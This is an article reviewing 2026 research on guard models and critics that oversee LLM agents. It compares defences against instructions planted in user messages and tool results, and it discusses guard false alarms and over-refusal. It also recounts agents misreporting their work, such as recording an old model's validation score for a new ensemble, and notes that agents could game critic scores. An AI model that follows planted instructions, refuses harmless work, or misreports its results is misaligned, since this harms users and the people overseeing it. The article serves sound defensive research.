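The paper's main claim is that TS-Flow reduces harmful tool calls by 65% on average and improves the completion of harmless tasks under attack by about 10%. The first figure matches the table's drop of 65 percentage points, which is a 93% reduction in successful attacks. The second is harder to trace, since the gains in these six comparisons average 6.8 points and range from 0.2 to 15.9.

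Explaining protected agents almost as much as aborting did and let them complete many more tasks. The gap in completed tasks was widest when the planted instructions were in the user's message, where agents completed 3–4% of tasks with LlamaFirewall, which aborts, and 19–30% with TS-Flow, which explains. This gap may not come entirely from explaining, because LlamaFirewall also filters inputs with a second model. Aborting did slightly better on AgentHarm's harmful requests, which contain no innocent task to save. GPT-4o refused 96.6% of them with LlamaFirewall, 94.3% with TS-Flow and 62.5% without a guard.

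Guarded agents also took fewer steps on AgentDojo, since they no longer pursued the attacker's task. GPT-4o's average fell from 6.4 steps to 3.8, but its input grew by 36% and Qwen's by 89%, mostly because of the guard's messages.

### Proceed, revise or refuse

TS-Guard's message ends with the same vague suggestion regardless of whether the agent should revise its plan or give up. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Tri-Guard, a 9-billion-parameter guard, to choose between three decisions. "Proceed" runs the call. "Refuse" ends the task with an explanation to the user. "Update" sends the agent back to revise its plan, up to three times, with feedback. The feedback covers what the user wanted, where the agent's reasoning went wrong, what the call would do, whether it serves the user's goal, and what security problem is present.

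GPT-5.4 wrote the training feedback for recorded attempts. The correct decision was "update" if planted instructions had misled the agent, because the user still had a legitimate task, and "refuse" if the request itself was harmful. Sun and colleagues discarded any feedback that reached a different decision.

These are the results for Qwen3-32B on ASB, with instructions planted in tool results:

| Set-up | Attack succeeded | Task completed | Agent refused |
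|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 99.5% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| TS-Flow with TS-Guard | 10.2% | 16.0% | 51.4% |
| Three-decision system with TS-Guard | 4.2% | 0.6% | 94.6% |
| Three-decision system with untrained Qwen3.5-9B | 4.8% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Three-decision system with Tri-Guard | 6.1% | 61.6% | 13.9% |

All the guards stopped most attacks, but only Tri-Guard left the agent able to do its tasks. The untrained model had the same three options but usually refused, so the benefit came from training it to recognise tasks worth continuing.

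This leniency lets more attacks through. When the planted instructions were in the user's own message, attacks succeeded in 13.0% of cases with Tri-Guard and 5.6% with the untrained model, averaged over four agents. The agents completed 64.5% of tasks with Tri-Guard and 26.3% with the untrained model. A developer whose agent handles payments might reasonably prefer the stricter guard.

TS-Flow looks much worse here than in Mou and colleagues' own test, where Qwen2.5-14B completed 58% of such tasks. The two tests use different agents and different scoring. Sun and colleagues count a task only if the agent carries out the whole workflow, usually at least two tool calls in the right order. Without a guard, their agent completed 1.6% of tasks, compared with 52% in the earlier test, so the scores aren't comparable.

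Tri-Guard made less difference to GPT-5.1's task completion. With instructions planted in tool results, the model completed 70.4% of tasks without the guard and 72.8% with it, while the rate of successful attacks fell from 27.4% to 11.4%. The guard's main drawback is delay. With Qwen3-32B, it increased the average time per step from 1.9 to 7.0 seconds.

### A block without reasons

The 4-billion-parameter guard in *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) also writes an analysis, but the agent never receives it. The system blocks the call and sends the agent a generic prompt to reflect and revise. The tests used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the agent. AgentDyn has longer tasks in which some third-party instructions are helpful, so a guard can't treat them all as attacks.

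| Guard | AgentDojo: attack succeeded | AgentDojo: task completed | AgentDyn: attack succeeded | AgentDyn: task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 89.7% | 21.2% | 73.3% |
| TS-Guard | 6.2% | 92.8% | 13.8% | 70.0% |
| StepGuard | 1.2% | 90.7% | 9.3% | 66.7% |

Averaged over the two benchmarks, StepGuard cut successful attacks by 77.3% in relative terms and reduced task completion by 2.8 points. TS-Guard was tested under the same rules and didn't pass its reasons to the agent, but the agent still completed slightly more AgentDojo tasks than it did without a guard. A capable agent can apparently recover from a block that comes without an explanation. But since every guard used the same generic message, the results don't show whether giving reasons would have helped further.

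### Do the reasons matter?

Mou and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-14B on ASB. When the agent received only the safety rating, attacks succeeded in 26.0% of cases and the agent completed 52.5% of tasks. With the full message, the figures were 7.0% and 58.1%. The agent can tell from a rating that something is wrong, but not which instructions in its prompt to ignore. The full message identifies those instructions, and a weaker agent probably needs that information more.

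However, the full message is longer and more alarming, which alone might make an agent cautious. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied guards that predict the consequences of an action, and found that safety gains could persist even when the predictions were corrupted. They also compared predictions offered as advice with predictions that could block an action. On digital office tasks, the average safety score across four agents was 70.8 without predictions, 70.3 with advice and 77.5 with blocking. Agents that consulted the advice usually changed their action, but seldom to a safer one. Blocking used 6.3 times as many tokens as running without predictions, and on simulated household tasks neither method improved safety consistently.

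The cleanest comparison comes from *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), whose guard is a program rather than a language model. It checks each call against customer-service policies written as formal rules. In one setup, the agent learned only that a blocked call had not run. In the other, it also learned which rule the call broke and got a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm. Across five Qwen models on τ²-bench, the explanations clearly helped agents avoid repeating forbidden calls, cutting blocked calls from 983 to 719, and raised the number of actions that agents recovered from 34 to 48. Task success improved much less, from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance (p = 0.13), and it fell from 75.9% to 71.2% for the largest model.

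There are also reasons to withhold an explanation. An attacker may already be influencing the agent that receives it, and a detailed objection reveals more about what the guard checks for than a bare refusal does. The guard's input, like that of Anthropic's advisor, includes any hostile text in the history, which could distort its explanation. These arguments are based on how the systems work, not on measured effects.

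A sensible compromise is to log the guard's full reasons for the developer and tell the agent only what it needs to continue, for instance that the instruction did not come from the user. If the request is plainly harmful, the agent needs no guidance on how to revise its plan.

### Harmless requests with harmful side effects

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) studies agents that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. In its tasks, the user's request is harmless and nobody has planted anything malicious, but the agent can still do damage. In one task, the user wants to clear their YouTube history, and the browser also holds other history that the agent should leave alone.

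The guard is a general-purpose model prompted to label a proposed action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe, based on the request and the current screen. When it blocks an action, the agent receives a brief reason and has two more tries before the run ends.

The best guard, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, labelled 79.9% of 324 actions correctly. It was right about all 49 actions from ordinary runs but only half of the 58 from tasks with hidden side effects. On 45 full tasks of the second kind, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent, it made little difference:

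| Outcome | No guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Completed safely | 28 | 28 |
| Completed with a harmful side effect | 17 | 15 |
| Ended after too many blocks | – | 2 |

The guard made one unsafe run safe and stopped another, but most of the unsafe runs stayed unsafe. It also stopped a run that had succeeded without it.

### False alarms

Zheng and colleagues examined all 307 of StepGuard's false alarms on fixed test sets. In 43.6% of them, the agent used a sensitive tool for a harmless purpose. In another 25.7%, the agent came across something suspicious but handled it safely, and in 20.8% the guard flagged clumsy work, such as inefficient planning, as dangerous.

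False alarms are especially damaging on AgentHarm's harmless tasks. StepGuard cut the score for harmful behaviour from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of the harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%. ShieldAgent-THU had the lowest harm score, 1.3, but the agent completed only 18.7% of the harmless tasks. Tri-Guard had a milder version of this problem, with agents refusing 12–19% of the harmless requests, compared with 0–4% when unguarded.

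StepGuard's training tries to limit this. Its examples include harmless uses of the same tools that appear in the attacks. The reinforcement learning also gives extra weight to whichever kind of call the guard currently judges worse:

$$\omega_{\text{safe}} = 1 + 2\max(-\Delta, 0), \qquad \omega_{\text{unsafe}} = 1 + 2\max(\Delta, 0).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the guard's accuracy on safe calls minus its accuracy on unsafe ones, adjusted for a target gap. If $\Delta$ is −0.10, each safe example counts 1.2 times as much. Compared with ordinary training, this weighting raised task completion on AgentDojo from 85.3% to 90.7%, while successful attacks rose from 0.9% to 1.2%.

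Even a low rate of false alarms adds up over a task. TS-Guard flagged 7.4% of the safe AgentDojo calls. If its errors were independent, an agent making ten safe calls would face at least one false alarm in 54% of tasks, though errors probably cluster in certain tasks, which would lower that share. A system that aborts at each alarm would lose all of those tasks, but if the agent can revise its call instead, it may lose only a step.

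## Critics that score the work against a checklist

An agent can make only safe, sensible tool calls and still produce worthless work. In one contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, an agent had to sort voice clips into 12 spoken commands. A wrong file path made every test clip load as silence, and the agent answered "unknown" for all 158,538 of them. None of the agent's commands failed, so the transcript showed no sign of trouble.

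Naik, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPRA*, built a critic that catches this kind of error. The critic, itself an agent, opened the predictions file, found identical probabilities for every clip, traced them to the wrong path and told the first agent what to fix. A critic that only reads the transcript may repeat the agent's mistakes, because the transcript is the agent's own account of its work. This critic has instructions to treat every reported score as unverified until it has reproduced the number itself.

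### How a review works

The critic, Claude Sonnet 4.6, can read the agent's files but not change them. It writes and runs its own checks in a separate folder. It can also search the transcript, which is saved as a text file. In short trials, this worked better than adding each batch of new steps to the critic's prompt.

Each review covers a checklist of good practices, which the paper calls rubrics. For item $j$, the critic returns the probability $p_j$ that the agent has satisfied it, its importance $i_j$ at this stage of the work, a reason and a suggested action. The agent receives only the items with

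$$i_j \geq 0.5 \quad\text{and}\quad p_j < 0.6,$$

in order of importance. An item about the submission file, for instance, should get a low importance while the agent is still exploring the data. An earlier version reported every item. Most of them passed, and the agent's next action was much the same whether or not the report contained a failure.

The critic reviews the work every 10 agent turns on the easier tasks, every 20 on the harder ones, and whenever the agent tries to finish. If the critic finds an important failure in that final review, the agent gets one more round to fix it.

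### Recomputing a validation score

In a digit-recognition contest, the agent tried to finish with a reported accuracy of 99.22%. It got this figure from cross-validation. It split the training data into five parts, trained a model on four and predicted the fifth, then repeated this for each part so that every image had a prediction from a model that hadn't trained on it.

The critic compared the saved predictions with the true labels and got 98.99% accuracy, which didn't match the reported score. It found that the training script recorded each model's accuracy after its best pass through the data but made the predictions with the model from the last pass. The reported score was therefore for models that the agent wasn't using in its submission.

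The agent used its extra round to load the best versions and train again, and this time both calculations gave 99.12%. That figure is still slightly inflated, because the script chooses the best pass using the same images it uses to measure accuracy. The attempt beat 87% of the leaderboard, up from 73% for the previous one, but the agent had also switched networks, so the correction may explain only part of the rise.

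In a contest on heat-flux data, the agent adjusted its predictions with a calibration curve, which cut the error from 0.073994 to 0.073592, but it had fitted and tested the curve on the same rows. The critic repeated the test with separate rows for fitting and scoring. The error rose to 0.074386, worse than with no curve, and the agent withdrew the submission within two turns. Reading the code carefully could have revealed the flaw, but the critic had to run the test to show that the curve made the predictions worse.

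### Where the checklist comes from

Naik and colleagues derived checklist items from unsupervised attempts at 38 easy competitions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given each attempt's transcript and files, and whether the attempt ranked near the top or bottom for its task, and picked out behaviour that might explain the result. A second call grouped 519 of these observations into 17 checklist items, such as submitting the model with the best validation score. The researchers wrote two more items by hand to discourage the agent from repeating itself across attempts.

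The critic can also add checklist items for a single task after running a check to support them. In a contest to outline salt deposits in images, the agent planned to mark each image as all salt or no salt. The critic calculated that even perfect yes-or-no answers would score at most 0.52 and added an item requiring pixel-level outlines. The agent changed its method within five turns, and its work passed that item in all 21 later reviews.

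### Gains over the baselines

The agent, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder-Next, attempted each task five times. The table gives the average leaderboard percentile of its best attempt at each task, counting tasks without a valid submission as zero.

| Set-up | Easy (38 tasks) | Hard (54 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Original system, files erased between attempts | 44.5 | 21.3 |
| Files kept, no critic | 60.8 | 25.5 |
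| Files kept, DataPRM as critic | 54.6 | 23.1 |
| AdaPRA, critic reads but can't run code | 63.0 | 31.8 |
| AdaPRA, fixed checklist | 67.3 | 31.8 |
| AdaPRA | 69.0 | 36.1 |

The paper's main gains of 24.5 and 14.8 points include the benefit of keeping the agent's files. The critic accounts for 8.2 and 10.6 of those points, respectively. The hard tasks are the fairer test because the checklist came from ranked attempts at the easy ones.

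Someone using the system wouldn't know which of the five attempts was best. If only the last attempt counts, the critic still adds 10.0 points on the easy tasks and 8.0 on the hard ones, so the improvement doesn't depend on picking the best attempt afterwards.

The evidence for letting the critic run code is weaker. Running code added 6.0 points on the easy tasks (p = 0.012) and 4.3 on the hard ones (p = 0.077). But on the last attempt at the hard tasks, the agent did just as well with a critic that could only read files (30.4) as with one that could run code (30.2). Running code also isn't enough by itself, since the agent did worse with DataPRM, an earlier critic that runs code to score each step separately, than with no critic. However, DataPRM has only 4 billion parameters, so its size may explain the result, rather than its lack of a checklist.

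### Review frequency and cost

Naik and colleagues tested how often the critic should review the agent's work, making one attempt at each of the 38 easy tasks per setting. The average percentile was 48.4 without a critic, 49.9 with a review every 20 turns, 56.4 with one every 10 and 52.7 with one every 5. Reviewing every 5 turns may interrupt the agent too much, but with so few attempts, the difference between 5 and 10 turns could be noise. They reviewed every 20 turns on the hard tasks to save money, so more frequent reviews might have helped there.

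| Average per attempt | Easy, no critic | Easy, AdaPRA | Hard, no critic | Hard, AdaPRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's turns | 70.5 | 78.9 | 95.5 | 123.0 |
| Critic's turns | – | 142.4 | – | 125.3 |
| Cost | $1.00 | $7.50 | $1.80 | $8.20 |

The paper reports the number of turns and the cost in dollars, but not total tokens or elapsed time. The agent's time budget pauses while the critic works, and a single review may take up to an hour. A user with a deadline would have to wait for both the agent and the critic.

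One supervised attempt costs about as much as seven unsupervised ones on the easy tasks, or four to five on the hard ones. Naik and colleagues didn't test whether spending the same money on unsupervised attempts would close the gap, or how well Claude Sonnet 4.6 would do in the competitions by itself. The second comparison matters because the critic sometimes does part of the modelling. In a contest to identify icebergs, it calculated that a mix of 45% of one model's predictions and 55% of another's would cut the validation error from 0.303 to 0.241, and the agent submitted that mix.

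### The OpenHands critic: learning from a few known results

A design that uses much less compute reads the transcript once and returns only numbers. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained a 4-billion-parameter critic of this kind for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Each review takes about a second. According to OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026), real coding sessions rarely come with tests that settle whether the work is correct, and what matters is often whether the code survives review.

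The training data came from about 38,000 real conversations, which Wang and colleagues divided into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent finished. For about 4% of segments, they could measure

$$\text{code survival} = \frac{\text{the agent's lines that remain in the final merged change}}{\text{all lines the agent added or modified}}.$$

If the agent wrote 80 lines and 60 remain, survival is 0.75. The best version of the critic counted a segment as a success only if every line survived, so this segment would be a failure.

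OpenAI's o3 labelled every segment for 24 features, including skipped tests, repeated failed actions and user requests to undo the work, so that segments without a known result could also be used for training. The critic learned to predict these labels for every segment, and to predict success for segments where the result was known. It returns a probability for each feature and for success.

On real sessions, the critic scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 45% for a critic trained only on benchmark tasks. The first critic's precision of 60% and recall of 87% better indicate how it would perform in practice. Out of 100 segments, of which about 54 succeeded, it would reject 22, including 7 successes, and accept 31 failures.

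Wang and colleagues also used the scores to choose among eight attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified. On the 148 tasks where some attempts passed and others failed, the highest-scoring attempt passed 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random one. The gain over all 500 tasks was 4.7 points. A critic trained on code survival without the 24 features reached 63.6% on the same subset, so the checklist helped even though the final choice used only the success score. Accepting the first attempt that scored above 0.5 gained 17.7 points over a random choice and took 1.35 attempts on average. This beat choosing from all eight, which is odd because it used the same scores on fewer attempts.

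These tests concern selection, but OpenHands can also steer the agent. In its optional refinement mode, it sends the agent back to work if the success score is below 60% or the probability of any one problem is above 75%. The agent receives a message with the predicted chance of success, a list of problems such as "Insufficient Testing (82%)", and an instruction to check each requirement. By default, OpenHands can do this up to three times. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether these messages improve the work.

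### What a score adds to prose

A score lets software decide whether to interrupt the agent, which problems to list first and when to stop. If the critic wrote only prose, another model would have to make those decisions. A score can also show the agent how confident the critic is, which may help the agent decide whether to question an objection. Scoring the work again after a revision suggests whether the revision helped. Neither study compared agents that saw the scores with agents that saw only the text.

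A score doesn't show the agent what to change, however. In OpenHands' sample program for this feature, the agent has to write a word counter that treats "well-known" as one word. If the counter treats it as two, the critic might give "insufficient testing" a score of 82%, and the agent would still have to find the bug. A critic with tools could run the program on "well-known" and report that it counted two words instead of one.

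AdaPRA's results suggest that agents act more readily on specific faults than on broad advice. On the hard tasks with the fixed checklist, agents resolved 83% of warnings about the submission file within the same attempt, but only 16% of warnings that they had tried too few kinds of model. Trying more kinds of model also takes more work than fixing the file, which is another possible reason for the difference.

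### Satisfying the checklist instead of the task

In a contest to predict who survived the Titanic, the agent had submitted the same kind of model four times, and the critic asked for something different. The agent then combined several models by voting, which changed 26 of the 418 predictions. It never calculated a validation score for the combined model and recorded the old model's score in its place. The critic objected, including at the final review, but the attempt ended without a correction. The submission rose from the 33rd to the 52nd percentile because it got two more passengers right, which looks more like luck than a better method.

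A checklist item can also be wrong. In a contest to predict the strength of concrete, the critic added an item requiring the predictions to vary at least 80% as much as the true values. For a well-calibrated model, that ratio depends on the prediction error:

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{predicted}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} = \sqrt{1 - \frac{\text{RMSE}^2}{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2}}.$$

With a root-mean-square error (RMSE, a measure of typical error) of 12.1 and true values with a standard deviation of 16.4, the ratio is about 0.68. Reaching the 0.80 that the checklist item required would take an RMSE of about 9.8. The agent tried to comply by giving strong samples more weight, which raised the ratio from 0.664 to 0.680 but slightly increased the error. The item was still failing when a later attempt reached the 91st percentile, the best result on that task. The critic never removed the item, and across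 the main runs it added 177 items and removed none.

The OpenHands checklist has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues warn that agents could exploit the critic's score if it is used alone. In their data, SWE-bench attempts with insufficient testing succeeded 21 points less often than others. In real sessions the difference was 1 point, well within noise, and segments where the agent kept repeating a failed action succeeded 6 points more often. An agent that adds tests to clear a warning may therefore raise its score without making developers any more likely to keep its code.

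## An accurate failure predictor that made agents worse

A critic can predict very well which attempts will fail and still lower an agent's success rate. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Writer trained such a critic and used it to interrupt three agents. One agent's success rate on a set of questions fell from 64% to at most 38.5%. This happens mostly because interruptions rescue some attempts that would have failed but ruin some that would have succeeded, and an agent that usually succeeds has more attempts to ruin.

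### The critic and its two interventions

The critic is Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model retrained to estimate the probability that the current attempt will fail. It was trained on 7,636 steps from agents' attempts at two benchmarks, each step labeled with the final result of its attempt.

Vasudev and colleagues measured the critic's accuracy by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that the critic gives a higher failure score to a random step from a failed attempt than to a random step from a successful one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The critic scored 0.94 on new tasks, while the OpenHands critic scored 0.69 on real coding sessions.

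AUROC measures only how scores are ranked. A critic that gave every doomed step a score of 0.95 and every sound one 0.90 would have a perfect AUROC, but with an alarm threshold of 0.6 it would interrupt every attempt. Something similar seems to have happened here. In one run of 100 questions, the critic interrupted Qwen3-8B at least three times on 78 of them, although the agent failed only 42 without the critic.

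Vasudev and colleagues therefore also tested a calibrated version, rescaling the scores to match actual failure rates more closely. This cut interventions per task from 2.50 to 0.73 for GLM-4.7, but only from 2.78 to 2.71 for MiniMax-M2.1.

The system intervenes when the predicted probability of failure exceeds 60%, up to three times in an attempt of 15 steps. It has two ways of doing so:

- Rollback undoes the agent's last action, restores the environment and lets the agent try again.
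- Append lets the action stand but adds a message that it may lead to failure, ending "Please reconsider your approach."

Neither tells the agent what is wrong.

### Three agents on three benchmarks

HotPotQA questions require combining facts from several documents, and GAIA contains varied assistant tasks that involve web pages and files. The critic was not trained on the third benchmark, ALFWorld. Each intervention ran with and without calibration, so every agent has four scores with the critic. Scores are success rates in percent, averaged over two or three runs.

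| Benchmark | Agent | No critic | With critic, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100 tasks) | Qwen3-8B | 57.0 | 49.7 to 54.7 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 66.7 to 70.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 34.7 to 38.5 |
| GAIA (30 tasks) | Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 8.9 to 14.5 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 to 31.1 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 12.2 to 16.7 |
| ALFWorld (202 tasks) | Qwen3-8B | 5.8 | 6.9 to 8.6 |
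| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 13.4 to 15.8 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 15.3 to 16.6 |

No agent improved on HotPotQA or GAIA. With only 30 tasks, GAIA can reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. MiniMax's loss of at least 30 points is well above that, but the smaller losses could be due to chance. The best result on ALFWorld was Qwen3-8B's gain of 2.8 points (p = 0.014). Correcting for the four versions tested raises the p-value to 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

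On HotPotQA, the share of questions MiniMax left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. A case from Qwen3-8B shows how this can happen. Asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, the agent immediately identified Laurie Metcalf. The critic flagged this answer, so the agent ran a search, which the critic also flagged. The agent continued until it ran out of steps, without ever giving an answer. Three interventions can't use up a whole attempt by themselves, so most of the lost steps must have gone into the extra work they prompted.

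### The threshold rule

Pushing an agent to do more research can help or hurt. Asked for the Cantonese slang term for Westerners that can also mean "ghost man", Qwen3-8B correctly answered "Gweilo" at its first step when it worked alone. After three interventions, it gave the answer in Chinese characters, which didn't count as correct. Asked whether Nick Carter or Brady Seals had released more solo albums, it first guessed Carter. After three interventions led it to look the question up, it correctly answered Seals.

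In the run of 100 questions, Qwen3-8B solved 58 by itself and failed 42. With the critic, 7 of the 42 failures became successes, a recovery rate of 17%. But 11 of the 58 successes became failures, a disruption rate of 19%, so the score fell by 4 points.

The general rule follows directly. Let $p$ be the agent's failure rate without the critic, $r$ the recovery rate and $d$ the disruption rate. The critic rescues a share $r$ of the failures and spoils a share $d$ of the successes, so the change in the success rate is

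$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d.$$

Steering helps if $p\,r > (1-p)\,d$. Adding $p\,d$ to both sides gives $p\,(r+d) > d$, or

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}.$$

In the HotPotQA run, the threshold is 0.19 / (0.17 + 0.19), or about 53%. The agent failed only 42% of the time, so the critic made the agent worse.

For ALFWorld, Vasudev and colleagues first ran a pilot on 50 tasks with Qwen3-8B. The agent failed 89% of the time, the recovery rate was 12% and the disruption rate was 56%. The failure rate exceeds the threshold of 0.56 / 0.68, or 82%. The expected gain is 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045, or about 4.5 percentage points. The critic disrupted more than half of the successes, but there were so few of them that recoveries still outnumbered disruptions.

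Now suppose another agent fails 30% of its tasks, and its critic is much better, with a recovery rate of 40% and a disruption rate of 20%. Out of 100 tasks, the critic rescues 12 of the 30 failures and spoils 14 of the 70 successes. The success rate drops from 70% to 68%, even though the critic is twice as likely to rescue a failing attempt as to spoil a good one. This critic would help only if the agent failed more than 33% of its tasks. For an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, as Claude Fable 5 does on SWE-bench Verified, the disruption rate would have to be less than a nineteenth of the recovery rate for a critic to help.

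### What a 50-task pilot can tell

Vasudev and colleagues recommend such a pilot before any deployment. The developer runs the agent on 50 to 100 tasks with and without the critic, estimates the three rates, and turns the critic on only if the failure rate exceeds the threshold by a safe margin.

The estimates rest on very few cases. The ALFWorld rates are consistent with 150 runs, three for each task, with the agent solving 16 without help. The disruption rate of 56% would then be 9 of those 16. Recoveries outnumbered disruptions by 16 to 9, but if changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this favourable to recoveries would occur about 11% of the time. The runs also repeat the same 50 tasks, which weakens the evidence further.

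On the pilot's own data, the threshold adds nothing to a plain comparison of success rates, because the failure rate exceeds the threshold exactly when recoveries outnumber disruptions, which is when the success rate goes up. The rule could be more useful for predicting what happens when the failure rate changes, but the pilot's rates correctly predicted a gain and greatly overestimated its size. On the full set of ALFWorld tasks, where Qwen3-8B failed 94% of the time, the rule predicts a gain of about 8 points using the pilot's recovery and disruption rates. Rollback gained 1.1 points with calibration and 2.1 without.

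One reason may be that an agent's results vary between runs even without a critic. On HotPotQA, Qwen3-8B solved 57% of the questions in an average run and 68% in at least one of two runs. About 11 questions in 100 therefore go from wrong to right on a second try, and about as many go from right to wrong. Ordinary variation could produce changes on the scale of those in the critic's run, which had 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions. This variation cancels out in the net result but inflates both the recovery and disruption rates. A better pilot would include a second set of runs without the critic. *From Uncertainty to Action* uses a similar control, subtracting the effect of rerunning the agent from the same step.

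Vasudev and colleagues attribute the differences between agents to their recovery and disruption rates, but their pooled counts for HotPotQA and GAIA don't fit the main results. For GLM-4.7, they list 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions, which would be a clear improvement, but GLM-4.7 improved on neither benchmark. The success rates are therefore safer evidence than the pooled counts.

### A larger critic, other wording and random alarms

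Vasudev and colleagues also trained four critics with 14 billion parameters, but none predicted failure better than the small one. The best reached an AUROC of 0.927, compared with 0.936 for the small critic, and one reached only 0.752. The researchers attribute this to the narrow training data, which came from only two benchmarks. None of the larger critics interrupted an agent, so the test shows only that this amount of data was not enough to make a larger model predict better.

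Changing the alarm threshold didn't make the critic helpful either. With calibrated rollback on HotPotQA, Qwen3-8B solved 54% of questions at the best threshold, 0.7, compared with 57% without a critic. At its usual threshold, the critic gave 51%, while intervening at random steps at the same rate gave 49%. With 100 questions, that difference is well within the noise. A predictor with an AUROC of 0.94 should have easily beaten random interventions, which suggests that its accuracy on the test data did not carry over to the moments when it intervened.

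Two further tests changed the message. The first removed the text but kept the rest of the intervention. This should leave no intervention in the append version, yet Qwen3-8B scored 52.0%, 5 points below its baseline and 2.3 points above its score with the warning. If scores can apparently fall 5 points with no intervention, a difference of 2 or 3 points between wordings means little.

In the second test, the agent's own model wrote a short explanation whenever the critic raised an alarm. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 49.7% with the standard warning to 54.0%, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. Vasudev and colleagues take this as evidence that richer feedback can disrupt as easily as it helps. However, the template they published for the test contains only an instruction to stop, the predicted probability of failure and a request to think more carefully, with no place for a description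 of the error. The model writing the message also had no information the agent lacked, and Huang and colleagues had already found that this kind of self-criticism tends to lower accuracy.

### Perfect prediction and second attempts

If a critic interrupted only attempts that were going to fail, it could not disrupt any successful ones, and the gain would be $p\,r$. Vasudev and colleagues estimated this upper bound for HotPotQA from their existing runs and compared it with running the agent twice and always keeping the better answer.

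| Agent | No critic | Rollback with perfect prediction | Better of two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

A perfect predictor could also achieve the results in the last column by abandoning every attempt that was going to fail and restarting. Restarting helped these agents more than being told to reconsider.

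Based on these figures, Vasudev and colleagues advise choosing among finished attempts whenever the disruption rate is higher than the recovery rate. That advice needs care, because steering helped in the ALFWorld pilot even though the disruption rate was almost five times the recovery rate. The figures in the last column also hold only if the selector always recognises the right answer. When the critic had to choose between a correct and an incorrect attempt, it picked the correct one in 7 of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and 2 of 8 for Qwen3-8B.

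Failure prediction also leaves out whether help would work. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed ALFWorld attempts from the same point and compared carrying on, handing over to an expert and giving up. When the predicted failure risk was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of situations and giving up in 48%, and the risk score did not distinguish these cases. On 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the expert, a controller trained on the results of handing over succeeded on 45%, while one that reacted to predicted failure succeeded on 37% and handed over more often.

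A critic may also correctly flag an error that the agent was about to fix itself, which makes the interruption unnecessary. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, examined 1,403 errors by agents using computers and websites, and found that the agents fixed 725 of them without help.

### A warning without a diagnosis

The main objection to *The Intervention Paradox* is that its interventions warned the agent of a problem without identifying it. An agent warned about a correct answer cannot tell whether the warning is justified, and the natural response is to change something. In Ray and Goyal's text games, agents also gained little from knowing that a command had failed until the message listed valid alternatives. The ceiling of 4 to 8 points therefore applies to rollback without a diagnosis. A better message could raise the recovery rate and therefore the ceiling.

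In *RIPPLE*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly with coding agents, starting from the same prefixes and varying only the critique. A full critique raised the recovery rate by 23.1 points and a generic one by 2.2, while a critique that pointed in the wrong direction lowered it by 14.2. Vasudev and colleagues used generic warnings.

In *Component Replacement in LLM Agents*, a review of 348 studies, Zhang and Chang (2026) argue that researchers should separate the value of detecting a problem from the value of the response that follows. Their clearest example is the system by Panthi and Abdelfattah that warns agents about silent tool failures. Moving the same number of warnings to other points in the task made no detectable difference (0.9 points, interval −4.4 to 6.1), so the measurable benefit came from what the warnings said.

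Even informative feedback can hurt an agent's performance. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, agents received critiques from a critic that had checked the environment, actions from a stronger model, or diagnoses with suggested next steps. When given at a random step, every kind of help lowered the average score of AppWorld attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, by up to 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other on a scale from 0 to 1. The choice of step therefore matters too. Informative critiques can still help more than they hurt, as when Caddie's trained critic roughly doubled a small agent's success on ALFWorld.

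### Training the agent to use criticism

Vasudev and colleagues attribute the bottleneck to how an agent uses corrections, but they kept their agents' weights frozen. A developer who can train the agent could also teach it to use criticism well.

*The Lighthouse of Language* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents Critique-Guided Improvement (CGI), which trains both the agent and the critic, each a copy of Llama-3-8B. Before every step, the agent proposes five actions. The critic judges whether each action is possible, efficient and useful for the task, then grades it and suggests a revision. The agent reads all five critiques and writes its final action. In one task, the agent has to measure the temperature of a substance in the bathroom. It proposes going there, and the critic tells it to pick up the thermometer in the kitchen first.

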